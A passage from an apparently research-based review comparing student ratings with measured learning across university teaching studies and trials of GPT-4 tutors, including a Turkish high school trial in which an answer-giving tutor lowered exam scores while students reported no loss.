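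After allowing for difficulty, students of the bottom quarter of instructors by overall rating got next-course grades 0.05 points lower than students of the middle half, and students of the top quarter got grades 0.03 points lower. The worst combination that a university would be likely to reward was a high rating with low difficulty, which lowered students' grades by 0.12 points. Students of demanding, disliked instructors gained 0.05 points. Fewer than 2% of instructors were both demanding and well liked, too few to estimate their effect with any confidence. All the estimates involving ratings compare students with equal first-course grades, so they may overstate how much harm popular, easy instructors do.

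### Teaching to the exam or for understanding

Carrell and West's most discussed explanation is that some professors teach to the exam. All calculus professors at the Air Force Academy receive a copy of the exam in advance. A professor can spend a week on the types of problem it contains or on why the methods work, and the second may help students more in a later engineering course. Students who practise those types of problem will do well on the exam and may well credit the professor.

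The results by rank and experience fit this explanation. Compared with lecturers, who are typically younger officers with master's degrees, associate and full professors had effects about 0.7 SD lower on calculus grades and 0.7 SD higher on later grades. The results were similar for professors with more than three years' experience. Perhaps newer teachers stick to the tested syllabus while senior ones go beyond it. But no one observed the lessons, and Carrell and West say they "can only speculate" about the mechanism.

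They mention two other explanations that don't require any difference in how well the professors covered the material. Students who get a high calculus grade with little work may expect the next course to be as easy and study less, while students with a disappointing grade may work harder later. Either effect would make professors who raised calculus grades look worse in the follow-on data, and the second would do so even if they taught just as well.

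At the Naval Academy, exam gains carried over to later courses, which counts against teaching to the exam as a general explanation. The two findings are compatible if some exams are easier to teach to than others. Insler and colleagues think lenient instructors do harm mainly by misleading students about how hard a subject is and how much work it needs. In support, they point out that leniency had a larger effect outside science and mathematics, in subjects where each course depends less on the content of the one before.

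Popular teachers may also keep students in a subject, a benefit that none of these explanations covers. Hoffmann and Oreopoulos (2009), in a study without random assignment, found that professors' ratings affected whether students dropped a course and whether they took more courses in the subject. Compulsory sequences allow fair comparisons of later grades, but they can't show this effect because students can't leave. The effect could matter a great deal for a tutor that learners can stop using at any time.

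### Rewarding teachers for their ratings

AI developers who train tutors on student ratings face a problem similar to one universities have long had. Wolfgang Stroebe, a social psychologist, argued in *Why good teaching evaluations may reward bad teaching* (2016) that basing teachers' pay and promotion on ratings encourages them to make courses easier and give higher grades, because they know students prefer both. Grades could then rise across a university without any improvement in learning.

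The evidence that students rate lenient teachers higher is fairly good. Braga and colleagues cite Krautmann and Sander (1999), who found that teachers who gave higher grades got better ratings even when their students had learned the same amount. Stuber and colleagues (2009) found that easiness accounted for half of the variation in overall quality scores on RateMyProfessors. But a course may seem easy because the teacher explains it well, and Timmerman (2008) found that learning partly explained the link between easiness and ratings.

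There is weaker evidence that teachers respond by lowering their standards. Braga and colleagues cite several studies showing that teachers respond to incentives, but those studies were done in schools and concern other rewards. Insler and colleagues call Stroebe's claim that lenient grading harms students speculative, because he inferred it from student evaluations. They test that claim more directly with their own data, but they compare lenient and strict instructors at one institution and don't show that anyone became lenient to get better ratings.

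Preventing lenient grading would not necessarily solve the problem. Calculus professors at the Air Force Academy marked jointly, so they could not inflate grades, but ratings still favoured the professors whose students did worse in later courses.

Grades may also rise for reasons unrelated to student ratings. Insler and colleagues note that colleges depend on money from tuition-paying students, alumni and donors, which gives administrators a reason to keep students happy even without surveys. Departments may compete for students by grading generously, and better-prepared students would earn higher grades under unchanged standards. Rising grades are therefore weak evidence that ratings caused the increase. A better test would compare universities that began using ratings in promotion decisions at different times, and check whether grades rose after each change while performance on common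 exams or in later courses did not.

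## Lectures and active classes in a Harvard physics course

Carrell and West couldn't tell what the popular calculus professors did differently in class. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* by deciding in advance how each lesson would run. They taught the same physics to Harvard students in lectures and in active classes, then tested the students after each class and asked them to rate it. Students scored higher after the active classes but rated them lower than the lectures.

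That format was active learning, a broad name for teaching in which students spend class time working on problems, usually in groups, instead of only listening. Many studies have found that it improves results in university science courses, although a 2023 review by Martella and colleagues found that most of these studies had several design weaknesses. University teachers have been slow to adopt it. A third of those who try it go back to lecturing, and many blame student complaints. Deslauriers says in Harvard Gazette's *Lessons in learning* that his team decided to take students at their word, since perhaps they really did feel they learned more from lectures.

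### Two classes, each taught both ways

The experiment took place in introductory mechanics courses that met for 90 minutes twice a week. The regular instructor lectured at a chalkboard, with frequent demonstrations and occasional quizzes. In week 12 of the 15-week term, the researchers randomly assigned each student to one of two rooms, where an instructor new to them taught the next two classes. One group had an active class on static equilibrium (the forces on objects at rest) and then a lecture on fluids. The other had a lecture on static equilibrium and an active class on fluids.

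The study used a crossover design. Every student attended one lecture and one active class, so a student who rates everything generously raises the ratings of both.

All students received the same handouts, which contained key equations, sample problems and blank space for answers. In the lecture, the instructor explained the ideas and solved the problems as smoothly as possible while students filled in the answers. In the active class, students first tried each problem in small groups while the instructor walked around asking questions and offering help, and then the instructor gave the same full solution as in the lecture. *Are students learning as much as they think they are?*, the researchers' summary in TheScienceBreaker, describes about six problems in an hour. Students in the active class spent about five minutes attempting each problem and five hearing the solution, while those in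 the lecture heard ten minutes of explanation on each.

Suppose the problem is a beam hinged to a wall and held up by a cable. In the lecture, the instructor calculates turning forces around the hinge, which eliminates the unknown force there and gives the cable's tension in one line, so the choice of the hinge looks obvious. A student in the active class may start from the middle of the beam and get stuck with too many unknowns. When the instructor then picks the hinge, the student has a reason to notice why.

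The researchers took several precautions against favouring one format. Both instructors had the same training in active learning and similar experience of lecturing. Another member of the team wrote the tests from a list of learning objectives, without seeing the slides, and the instructors never saw the tests. The two groups had similar midterm marks and similar scores on a standard test of mechanics. Of 157 students, 8 opted out or failed to finish, which left 149 across the two semesters of the experiment.

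At the end of each class, students rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they had enjoyed the class, that they had learned a great deal, that the instructor was effective, and that they wished all their physics courses were taught this way. The second rating is a judgement of learning, and the other three are satisfaction ratings like those on a course questionnaire. Students then took a test of 12 multiple-choice questions. They earned points for taking part, but their scores didn't affect their grades.

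### Higher scores and lower ratings

For both topics, students rated the lecture higher on all four statements but scored higher on the test after the active class. The researchers combined the four ratings into one measure and estimated the effect of the active class, holding topic, semester, instructor and students' earlier results constant. The active class raised test scores by 0.46 SD and lowered the combined rating by 0.56 SD. Results were almost the same when they used only the ratings of the statement about learning a great deal.

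If scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the active class did better on the test than about 68% of students in the lecture, but rated the class lower than about 71% of lecture students rated theirs. The test gain of 0.46 SD equals about one more correct answer out of 12. Students still felt that they had learned from the active class, but less than from the lecture.

Scores and ratings did not differ measurably between the two instructors. Students with better midterm marks did better on the tests but felt they had learned slightly less, by 0.20 SD for each SD of midterm marks.

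Each instructor taught one topic actively and the other by lecture, so the results don't rule out that both happened to be better at teaching the topic they taught actively. That would probably have raised the active classes' ratings too, but students rated those classes lower than the lectures. The Hechinger Report identifies the instructors as Deslauriers and McCarty themselves, who already favoured active learning. They may have taught the active classes with more conviction, but students found their lectures more enjoyable and easier to follow.

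A more important limitation is that students took the test minutes after the class, so it didn't measure what they remembered a week later. Deslauriers told The Hechinger Report that students won't remember a superstar's lecture an hour later, but his experiment didn't test this.

The comparison also exaggerates the usual contrast between lectures and active classes. The instructor talked for about half the time even in the active class, while the lecture had no questions or activities, which is rare in real courses. The results therefore apply to a highly polished lecture and a demanding active class, in a course where most students were considering a physics degree.

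### Why a smooth explanation feels like learning

People can't observe their own learning directly, so they estimate it from cues. One of the strongest is fluency, or how easy an explanation feels to follow. The beam solution is easy to follow partly because the lecturer has already made every difficult choice. The student takes this ease as a sign that she understands, although she may be unable to make those choices herself.

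Carpenter and colleagues (2013) tested this cue separately. They showed students a short video of a lecturer who either spoke fluently or spoke haltingly and unclearly while avoiding eye contact. Students who saw the poor delivery expected to remember less, but they recalled just as much as the others. The experiment also shows that a lesson doesn't teach more just because it is unpleasant. The Harvard students had to solve problems in their active classes, while poor delivery only makes listening harder.

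Interviews with 17 of the Harvard students suggest that fluency influenced them too. Fifteen found the active class disjointed compared with the lecture, and 14 mentioned frustration and confusion. Ten worried that no one would correct the mistakes they made in class. All but one said the lecture was more enjoyable and easier to follow. None complained about group work, which teachers often assume students dislike.

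Deslauriers and colleagues also tried to measure the link between fluency and the feeling of learning statistically. Students who agreed more strongly that the instructor was effective felt that they had learned more, by 0.51 SD, and once the researchers took this into account, it no longer mattered whether the class was active. They treat the question about effectiveness as a measure of fluency because students said in further interviews that they took it to mean clarity, organisation and flow. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the question is one of the four in the combined rating. A student who enjoyed a class will tend to answer all four generously, so the analysis may show little more than that the answers are correlated.

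A second explanation is that beginners are poor judges of their own learning because they lack the knowledge they would need to judge it. In the Harvard data, feelings of learning followed test scores somewhat more closely among students who knew more mechanics at the start. Poor self-judgement alone would make ratings noisy without favouring either format. Together with fluency, it can produce a bias, since students who can't judge what they know will rely more on how smooth the class felt. The researchers expect less well-prepared students to misjudge their learning more than the Harvard students did, but they didn't test any.

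The third explanation is that students who aren't used to working hard in class may take the struggle as a sign that they aren't learning. *Perceiving effort as poor learning* (2019) uses this idea to explain how learners choose their own study methods.

Andrew Gelman, a statistician who uses active learning in his own courses, doubts this third explanation. In his blog post *Students learn more from active classrooms, but they think they’re learning less!* (2023), he finds it more plausible that struggling with problems shows students how much they don't know. On this view, the lower ratings would be partly accurate. A student who couldn't find the right point on the beam has learned something about beams and discovered a gap in their knowledge that the student in the lecture shares without knowing it.

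The data can't show which of the two accounts is right, because the researchers asked students how much they felt they had learned, not how many questions they expected to get right. Predicted scores would show which group judged its learning more accurately. But the answer matters little to anyone using ratings to choose between formats, because the lecture would still have the higher average rating even if every student in the active class judged her own knowledge correctly.

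### Difficulties that help students remember

Robert Bjork uses the term "desirable difficulties" for techniques like the mixed problems that helped people remember how to find volumes and the spaced practice that helped postal workers retain their typing skills. Another is trying to recall or work out an answer before seeing it. In the active class at Harvard, students had to produce a solution, usually an incomplete or wrong one, before the instructor showed them the right one.

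Learners rarely recognise the benefit, even after experiencing it. Kornell and Bjork had people study some categories one at a time and others in mixed order. Most said that studying one category at a time had helped them more, even after taking a test on which they had done better with the mixed order. Kornell and colleagues found the same in 2010.

Bjork, Dunlosky and Kornell (2012) conclude from a review of such research that people's intuitions are unreliable guides to managing their own learning. They add that customs in training and education don't seem to be reliably based on an understanding of what works. Bjork and Yan (2016) point out that the problem grows as more learning takes place outside classrooms, where people decide what, when and how to study. In an essay for teachers and learners, Bjork and Bjork write that everyday experience doesn't seem to teach people which activities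 help them learn.

Difficulty helps only if students don't stay stuck. The Harvard students had a physicist walking around the room to help them, and they saw a full solution after about five minutes. An AI tutor that keeps asking questions and never gives the solution lacks the second safeguard.

### Telling students why effort helps

If students misread effort, a teacher might correct them by explaining the mistake. Deslauriers and colleagues tried this in another physics course that used the same kind of active class throughout. Near the start of the semester, the instructor gave a 20-minute talk on the evidence for active learning and on the experiment's finding that students' test scores and their feelings of learning moved in opposite directions. Students were most interested in the idea that a smooth explanation can mislead them.

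At the end of the semester, over 65% of students said their feelings about the effectiveness of active learning had significantly improved during the course, and 75% said the talk had helped them feel more favourable towards it. No comparison group took the course without the talk, so some of the change may have come from getting used to the classes or seeing exam results. Students may also have been polite about the talk, knowing their instructor wanted them to accept its conclusion. The researchers reported no effect on test scores.

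In interviews after the original experiment, 14 of the 17 students said seeing the results would change how they studied, but nobody checked whether it did. The researchers also recommend an early exam, so that students can measure their progress instead of guessing. The category experiments suggest that an exam may not be enough unless the teacher also shows students which method produced the better result.

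Ratings over a whole course may recover. Deslauriers told Inside Higher Ed that student ratings rose significantly in each of the dozen or so Harvard courses that he and his colleagues had converted to active learning. He believes students appreciate the method once they see evidence that they are learning, though a star lecturer might still get equal or better ratings. He gave no figures, and the converted courses may also have improved in other ways. In the same article, Viji Sathy, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, argued that universities that promote active learning should consider that teachers' ratings may fall. She thought that warning teachers and telling them to explain the method to students was not enough.

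A talk that persuades students to value struggle should raise their ratings of any class that makes them struggle, including one that is just confusing. Explaining the value of effort may help students persist with good teaching, but it doesn't make their ratings a more reliable training signal for distinguishing good teaching from bad.

### Results from other classrooms

For *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* (2021), Park, Harlow and colleagues surveyed 4,257 students in 25 introductory science and mathematics classes at a large public university. Using observers' records of what teachers and students did in each two-minute interval of class, they classified 15 classes as active and 10 as lecture-based. Group work took place in 26% of the intervals in the active classes and 3% in the lecture-based ones.

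In the lecture-based classes, 77% of students agreed that they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in the active classes. Students in active classes were also 0.16 SD less likely to find the material useful or important. Results were similar for students from minority groups under-represented in science and for other students. The survey took place in the last two weeks of term, so the gap remained after students had had most of the course to get used to the format.

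Park and colleagues then examined facilitation, or how well students thought their teacher ran the group activities. Students in active classes rated facilitation higher, and those who rated it higher felt that they had learned more. The researchers estimated that the gap in felt learning would have been 11.6 percentage points if facilitation had been equally good in both kinds of class, so better facilitation narrowed it by about two points. They controlled for many differences between students, teachers and departments, but did not assign anyone at random. Facilitation was also rated by students, so it raises the same doubt as the Harvard question on effectiveness. The study did not compare how much students had actually learned.

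*Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment that copied much of the Harvard design but found the opposite result. The participants were 146 second-year students at Baylor College of Medicine in Texas. Each had one lecture and one active session on consecutive days, one on high blood pressure and the other on reading electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Both formats used the same slides, clinical cases and multiple-choice questions. In the lecture, the instructor talked through the possible answers. In the active session, teams of four to six had a minute or two to discuss each question and choose an answer before the instructor explained it.

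Students scored 0.27 SD higher on a 12-question test after the active session (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.47). They also rated the session 0.56 SD higher (0.36 to 0.76) on four statements almost identical to those used at Harvard. The rating effect is the same size as at Harvard but in the opposite direction.

The average gain on the test came mostly from weaker students. Students with below-median grades in their first year gained about 0.48 SD from the active session, while those above the median gained 0.05 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero. Yet the stronger students rated the active session 0.48 SD higher, and the weaker students' ratings did not rise significantly more. Ratings and test scores both rose on average, but the stronger half of the class felt they had learned more without a detectable gain.

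A much smaller study, *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge* (Allen and Baughman, 2016), compared two versions of a workshop at Curtin University in Australia. Students in the active version took part in a memory experiment and analysed their own class's data, while students in the other version heard the tutor describe the experiment and analysed data supplied to them. The 25 students in the active version did slightly better on a five-question quiz than the 14 in the other (3.72 against 3.43), but the two groups' evaluations and satisfaction didn't differ reliably. With only 39 students, the study could easily have missed a real difference in ratings. Students could complete the online questionnaire, which included the quiz, up to 48 hours after the class, so their quiz scores may not reflect only what they remembered.

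| Study | Students | What the active class did | Test result, compared with the lecture version | Ratings, compared with the lecture version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deslauriers and colleagues | 149 in physics | Tried each problem for about five minutes | 0.46 SD higher | 0.56 SD lower |
| Boedeker and colleagues | 146 in medicine | Discussed each question for one to two minutes | 0.27 SD higher | 0.56 SD higher |
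| Park and colleagues | 4,257 in 25 science classes | Group work in about a quarter of class time | Not compared | 9.5 points fewer felt they learned a great deal |
| Allen and Baughman | 39 in research methods | Took part in an experiment and analysed the data | 0.29 points higher out of 5 | No reliable difference |

### Why the medical students preferred the active session

Boedeker and colleagues suggest that their students were better judges of their own learning because they had already finished a degree and a year of medical school. The Harvard study gives this some support, since students with more prior knowledge judged their own learning somewhat better. But the students with the best grades rated the active session higher even though it helped them little, which they should have noticed if skill at judging learning were the main reason.

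Familiarity may have helped the medical students, who had worked in teams during their first year and so were less likely to take the effort as a sign of failure. The survey by Park and colleagues weakens this explanation because the lower ratings in it persisted to the end of term, though one term is shorter than the medical students' year of teamwork.

The two active formats also required very different amounts of effort. At Harvard, students spent about five minutes on a problem that they initially didn't know how to solve. The medical students chose from a list of answers after a minute or two and then heard the explanation, so they had much less time to get confused. Gelman had similarly suggested that teachers end the Harvard classes with straightforward practice to reassure students. The easier session might explain the medical students' smaller gain on the test, but the subjects and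 tests differ too much to say.

Finally, the lectures differed. Deslauriers and McCarty tried to make theirs as fluent as possible, and The Hechinger Report describes McCarty as a former opera singer and a natural performer. The medical school chose its lecturers for their expertise and teaching experience, and they mainly talked through multiple-choice questions at eight in the morning. Students there may simply have enjoyed the discussion more than these lectures.

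All these explanations are compatible with students rating classes higher when they felt clearer and more enjoyable, whether or not they taught more. That would also explain why the stronger medical students liked the active session without measurably gaining from it. An experiment could test this by separately varying the polish of the lecture and the difficulty of the active class. If this explanation is right, students would rate active classes above dull lectures but below polished ones, even if they learned the same amount from both kinds of lecture.

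## Two GPT-4 tutors in a Turkish high school

In autumn 2023, a University of Pennsylvania team tested two AI tutors on nearly a thousand students at a large high school in Turkey (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*). Students who practised mathematics with a chatbot much like ChatGPT scored 48% higher in practice than classmates without AI, but 17% lower on a later exam that everyone took without help. Students whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions scored 127% higher than the classmates without AI in practice and about the same on the exam. After each exam, the researchers also asked students how much they had learned and how well they had done, so the trial shows what a developer without the exam results would have seen.

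### One model with two sets of instructions

Both tutors ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time. They looked identical to students and differed only in the hidden instructions the researchers gave the model. GPT Base, the answer-giving tutor, was given the current problem and told to help the student and "follow the student's instructions carefully". GPT Tutor, the hint-giving tutor, was told never to reveal the full solution. Teachers also gave it the correct solution to each problem and advice on common mistakes.

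One problem asked for the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The given line has a slope of 2/3, so the answer is y = (2/3)x + 13/3. A student who asked GPT Base for the answer would typically get the whole solution. GPT Tutor would ask what she had tried so far. If she said the slope was 2, it would warn her that the equation wasn't yet in the form that shows the slope. If she was still stuck, it could give her the next step.

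In each of the four 90-minute sessions, the teacher reviewed a topic, students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The practice and the exam both counted towards students' grades, which gave them a reason to get the practice problems right by any means available.

The school fills most of its classes at random, and the researchers randomly assigned whole classes to GPT Base, GPT Tutor or a control group that had only books and notes. Hired graders marked the work so that teachers' expectations couldn't affect the results. The main analysis covers 839 students and leaves out the honours classes, which the school doesn't fill at random.

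### Grades with and without the tutor

The percentages look dramatic partly because average grades were low. An early version of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports the effects in grade points. The table converts them to a 100-point scale and adds each tutor's estimated effect to the control group's average.

| Group | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
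| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice grades by 13.7 points, or 48% of the control group's average of 28.4. It lowered exam grades by 5.4 points, or 17% of the control average of 32.1 (about 0.19 SD). GPT Tutor raised practice grades by 36.1 points, and its effect on exam grades, −0.4 points, was indistinguishable from zero.

It is fairly certain that GPT Base caused a loss, but the size of the loss is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 10 points, and a simpler comparison of the groups' averages gives a loss of 3.5 points, or 11%. For GPT Tutor, the interval runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2, so a large benefit is unlikely.

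Students earned nearly two-thirds of the marks in practice with GPT Tutor's help. When they then worked without it in the same session, they earned less than a third on similar problems. Practice grades therefore mostly measured what the student and the tutor could do together. Both tutors also narrowed the spread of grades in practice, which made weaker students appear to be catching up, but the spread did not narrow on the exam.

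Students took the exam straight after practice, so it gives little evidence of what they remembered weeks later. The trial also covered only mathematics, at one school, when chatbots were still a novelty. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, says in Dolan (2026), *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*, that he hadn't expected AI to harm learning and that the team tested only one tool, with fairly simple instructions.

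### What students thought, and what they scored

Students answered five questions at the end of each exam, before they knew their marks. The table compares the tutor groups' exam grades and answers to four of these questions with the control group's. All rows except the minutes are in SDs. For the opinion questions, these are SDs of the underlying opinion that the researchers assumed, in their statistical model, to determine each multiple-choice answer.

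| Measure | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| How much they thought they had learned | −0.08 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| How well they thought they had done on the exam | −0.02 (not significant) | +0.13 |
| How useful they found the practice for the exam | +0.11 (not significant) | +0.27 |
| Exam minutes they would give up to have AI help | +2.2 | +3.7 |
| Exam grade | −0.19 | −0.01 (not significant) |

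Students who had used GPT Base did worse than the control group but thought they had learned and performed about as well. They gave these answers just after trying the exam problems on their own, and still didn't notice the loss. Students who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better than the control group when they hadn't. Their average rating of their own performance was 0.13 SD higher, which would put it above about 55% of the control group's ratings.

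Bastani and colleagues compare this mismatch to the Harvard physics experiment, in which students felt they had learned less from the classes that taught them more. The Turkish mismatch is smaller and less certain. The estimate of how much GPT Base students thought they had learned is too imprecise to rule out a drop of about 0.23 SD, which would match their real loss. The evidence that they missed the loss is stronger for the question about exam performance, where a drop larger than about 0.17 SD is unlikely. Knowledge at Wharton, published by the business school where several of the researchers work, describes students who used AI, including high achievers, as overly optimistic about their learning. GPT Tutor students were too optimistic about their exam performance but didn't claim to have learned significantly more than the control group.

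A student who would give up 3.7 minutes of a 30-minute exam to use the tutor is making a sensible trade, because the tutor would raise her grade. Her answer shows that she values the tutor's help during the exam, but a developer could easily misread it as a sign that the tutor teaches well.

### How students used each tutor

Students mostly used GPT Base to get solutions. In the first session, 38% of their opening messages on a problem repeated the question and 29% asked for the answer. By the fourth session, 26% repeated the question and 36% asked for the answer, so the habit changed little with experience.

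Students sent more messages per problem with GPT Tutor, and the number grew over the sessions. They also spent 13% more time with it. Opening messages that repeated the question fell from 31% in the first session to 13% in the fourth, while a standard request for help in working out the problem became common. In the fourth session, 24% of opening messages offered an answer for the tutor to check. The researchers count these as signs of real engagement. Some of the answers may have been guesses, because GPT Tutor was instructed to say whether an answer was correct. It was also supposed to ask for an explanation, but by then the student could write the answer down.

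GPT Base was also right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times. Students might therefore have done worse on the exam because it taught them wrong methods, and not because they copied its answers. To test this, the researchers compared problems it often got wrong with problems it rarely got wrong. Its errors in method lowered practice grades but had no detectable effect on the matching exam problems, as one would expect if students copied solutions without learning from them. Its arithmetic errors lowered practice grades about as much as its errors in method, though students who were reading the solutions should have caught the arithmetic errors more easily.

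Copying is the more plausible explanation, but the analysis is inconclusive. On problems that GPT Base always solved correctly, the estimated exam loss was 3.5 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. There is also weak evidence that its arithmetic errors lowered exam grades.

### Choosing a tutor without the exam

A developer who tested only GPT Base, using practice grades and surveys but no exam, would probably have released it. Practice grades rose by almost half, students reported no loss of learning, and they wanted to keep the tool.

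A developer testing both tutors would have preferred GPT Tutor on every available measure, including engagement. That would have been the right choice, since GPT Tutor students did better on the exam than GPT Base students. But the developer would also have expected GPT Tutor to teach more than a textbook, and the exam results don't support that. The students' ratings ranked the two tutors correctly but didn't show whether either was better than no AI.

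Even the correct ranking may have depended on GPT-4's weakness at mathematics. A student who copies wrong answers gets low practice grades and may come to see the tool as less useful. On problems that GPT Base always solved correctly, it raised practice grades by an estimated 36 points, about the same as GPT Tutor's 34. A more accurate answer-giving model might therefore have matched the hint-giving tutor on practice grades, and students might have preferred it for saving them effort, though the trial can't show whether they would have.

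### Free access to a tutor in Berlin

Students sometimes learn more with an unrestricted tutor. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tested 334 university students in a Berlin laboratory. Each student read a short excerpt from an economics textbook, took a baseline test, and then had 25 minutes to study a second excerpt. One group had only the text, another also had a GPT-4 tutor throughout, and a third got the tutor after ten minutes of reading. All the students then took the same 25-question test without the text or the tutor, and earned €0.25 for each correct answer.

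Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that students who had to read before using the tutor would do best. They expected students with free access to turn to the tutor too early because chatting is more enjoyable than reading. Instead, free access raised test scores by 0.34 SD compared with the text alone, while delayed access raised them by 0.13 SD, which was not significant. The difference between the two tutor groups was 0.21 SD and only marginally significant (p = 0.066), so the evidence that free access beats delayed access is weaker than the evidence that it beats the text alone.

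Students with free access read the text for 5.7 minutes on average before sending their first message, then gradually used the tutor more. Students with delayed access sent a burst of messages as soon as the tutor appeared, as though they had been saving up questions. The gains seemed to come mainly from students with low baseline scores and from those who said they rarely procrastinated, but the researchers treat these comparisons as only suggestive.

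Students' opinions were not a guide to which arrangement was better. Students with delayed access enjoyed preparing for the test significantly more than the control group did, by 0.31 SD. Those with free access enjoyed it 0.20 SD more than the control group, but that difference was not significant, and the two tutor groups didn't differ reliably from each other. Both tutor groups were also about 0.2 SD more confident about their test scores than the control group. Students with delayed access were therefore somewhat overconfident, while those with free access were slightly underconfident because their scores had risen by more.

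Students were also poor judges of how to use the tutor. When asked how long someone should read before using it, the control group said about 17 minutes on average and both tutor groups said about 15.5, but the students who did best had waited less than six minutes.

Differences between the tasks may explain the harm in Turkey and the benefit in Berlin. The Turkish students were solving problems for a grade, and GPT Base could give them the solutions. The Berlin students had nothing to hand in, so they had no reason to copy, and the tutor was useful mainly for explaining the text. They also took the test immediately and couldn't take notes, so the control group could only read.

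The comparison group affects such results. In a study of reading tasks in secondary schools, Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) compared a chatbot with note-taking, another active way of studying and so a harder standard than reading alone. Students could also choose how long to spend, so AI could change both how much they studied and how much they learned per minute.

### Essays with and without ChatGPT

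Writing an essay offers more opportunity for copying. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Half of the students could use ordinary ChatGPT or any other AI tool, and the rest could not use AI. All students then took a short test without help. About a week later, without having been told to expect it, they took a longer test and wrote another essay, again without AI.

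Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher on the first test than the other group, which averaged 56.3%. A week later they were ahead by 3.9 points (0.21 SD), just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.068). Graders who didn't know which group had written each essay rated the AI group's unaided essays 0.24 SD higher. The AI group also enjoyed the task 11% more, and 88% of those who used AI said it had helped.

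In this experiment, students liked AI and learned more with it. But students with and without AI rated their knowledge of the topic almost identically on a scale from 0 to 10, so their ratings did not reflect the gain.

The size of the gain is somewhat uncertain. AI access increased cheating on the first test, and excluding students who admitted to breaking the rules cuts the effect from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. Proctors saw no cheating at the second session, and students reported none. The estimates have also changed between versions of the paper. In a March 2026 draft for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, Contractor and Reyes reported gains of 0.25 SD immediately and 0.27 SD a week later, with 13% higher enjoyment.

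The conversation logs help explain why free access helped. Most students who used ChatGPT asked it to explain things. The researchers classed 61% of users as working with the AI, 9% as having it do the work for them, and 27% as doing both. Those who had it do the work submitted better essays at first, but had no advantage in the unaided essays a week later. This comparison is weak evidence because the group was only a handful of students and they chose how to use the tool, but it fits the results from Turkey, where copying was the norm.

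Contractor and Reyes also averaged the results of 14 other studies of AI and learning and found a gain of 0.19 SD, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.29. The loss from GPT Base is unusual compared with those results. The studies vary too much in their tools and tasks for the average to predict a particular tutor's effect.

Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI alone may not be enough*, found a pattern similar to GPT Tutor's with a system that reviewed students' mathematical proofs and included a chatbot for questions. In an experiment with 148 students, the system improved homework but had no significant effect on exams. In interviews, 19 students praised its accessibility and how well it met their learning needs, though some worried about relying on it too much. That worry was reasonable, and a thumbs-up on a helpful reply would not have recorded it.

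### Misjudged learning after AI help

The trials in Turkey, Berlin and Middlebury all measured both students' opinions and their unaided results. The table compares each AI group with students in the same study who had no AI.

| AI group | Unaided test | Enjoyment or perceived usefulness | Students' judgement of their own result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, GPT Base | 0.19 SD lower | Practice no more useful | No different |
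| Turkey, GPT Tutor | No different | Practice more useful | Thought they had done better |
| Berlin, free access | 0.34 SD higher | Enjoyment 0.20 SD higher (not significant) | Confidence 0.20 SD higher (marginally significant) |
| Berlin, delayed access | 0.13 SD higher (not significant) | Enjoyment 0.31 SD higher | Confidence 0.22 SD higher |
| Middlebury, ChatGPT allowed | 0.28 SD higher | Enjoyment 11% higher | Rated their knowledge no differently |

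Students sometimes overestimated what they had gained from AI and sometimes missed a real gain. They judged their own results to be somewhere between no different and about 0.2 SD higher, while the effect on their scores ranged from a loss of 0.19 SD to a gain of 0.34 SD. A developer who relied on these judgements could not have told the harmful tool from the helpful ones.

One reason may be that AI help increases confidence whether or not the help is good. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026) reports an experiment in which 342 undergraduates in China worked on reasoning tasks, some with ChatGPT. Open access to ChatGPT made students more confident in their final answers, yet they accepted 62.4% of its incorrect recommendations. When students had to reflect briefly on its advice before answering, they accepted 39.7%. The experiment measured decisions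 students made while they had access to AI, so it doesn't show whether reflection would improve their judgements of what they had learned.

Students may judge the effect of AI better if they are asked about it directly. At the end of the Middlebury experiment, all students estimated how much access to AI had changed their test scores, or would have changed them. The estimates of students who had been allowed AI were close to the measured effect, while those who had been forbidden it overestimated the effect. The Turkish students also gave their opinions just after an unaided exam, but the researchers asked them how well they had done, not how much the tutor had helped or harmed their grade.

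## Tutors that ask questions and tutors that explain

The hint-giving tutor in Turkey responded only when students asked for help. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) compared written feedback with a tutor that started a conversation after every answer. Learners scored somewhat higher with this tutor and liked it best, although the researchers had expected them to find its questions tiring and learn nothing extra from them. Learners also rated explanations as more helpful than the correct answer alone, but the explanations did not reliably teach them more.

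### Four kinds of feedback on a fencing problem

The researchers preregistered the experiment, recording their predictions and planned analyses before collecting data. They recruited adults in the United States through an online platform and gave them a screening problem. A farmer has 200 feet of fencing for a rectangular enclosure beside a river, and the river side needs no fence, so an equation for the two side lengths is x + 2y = 200. The researchers paid and dismissed the 470 people who solved it. The experiment covered 400 people who got it wrong, with an average age of about 40.

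These participants attempted three practice problems, each with a new complication: a gate, internal fences that divide a yard, and sides that cost different amounts per foot. They sketched each situation, typed an equation and then received one of four kinds of feedback, which the researchers assigned at random:

- The correct-answer group saw whether their equation was right and what the correct one was.
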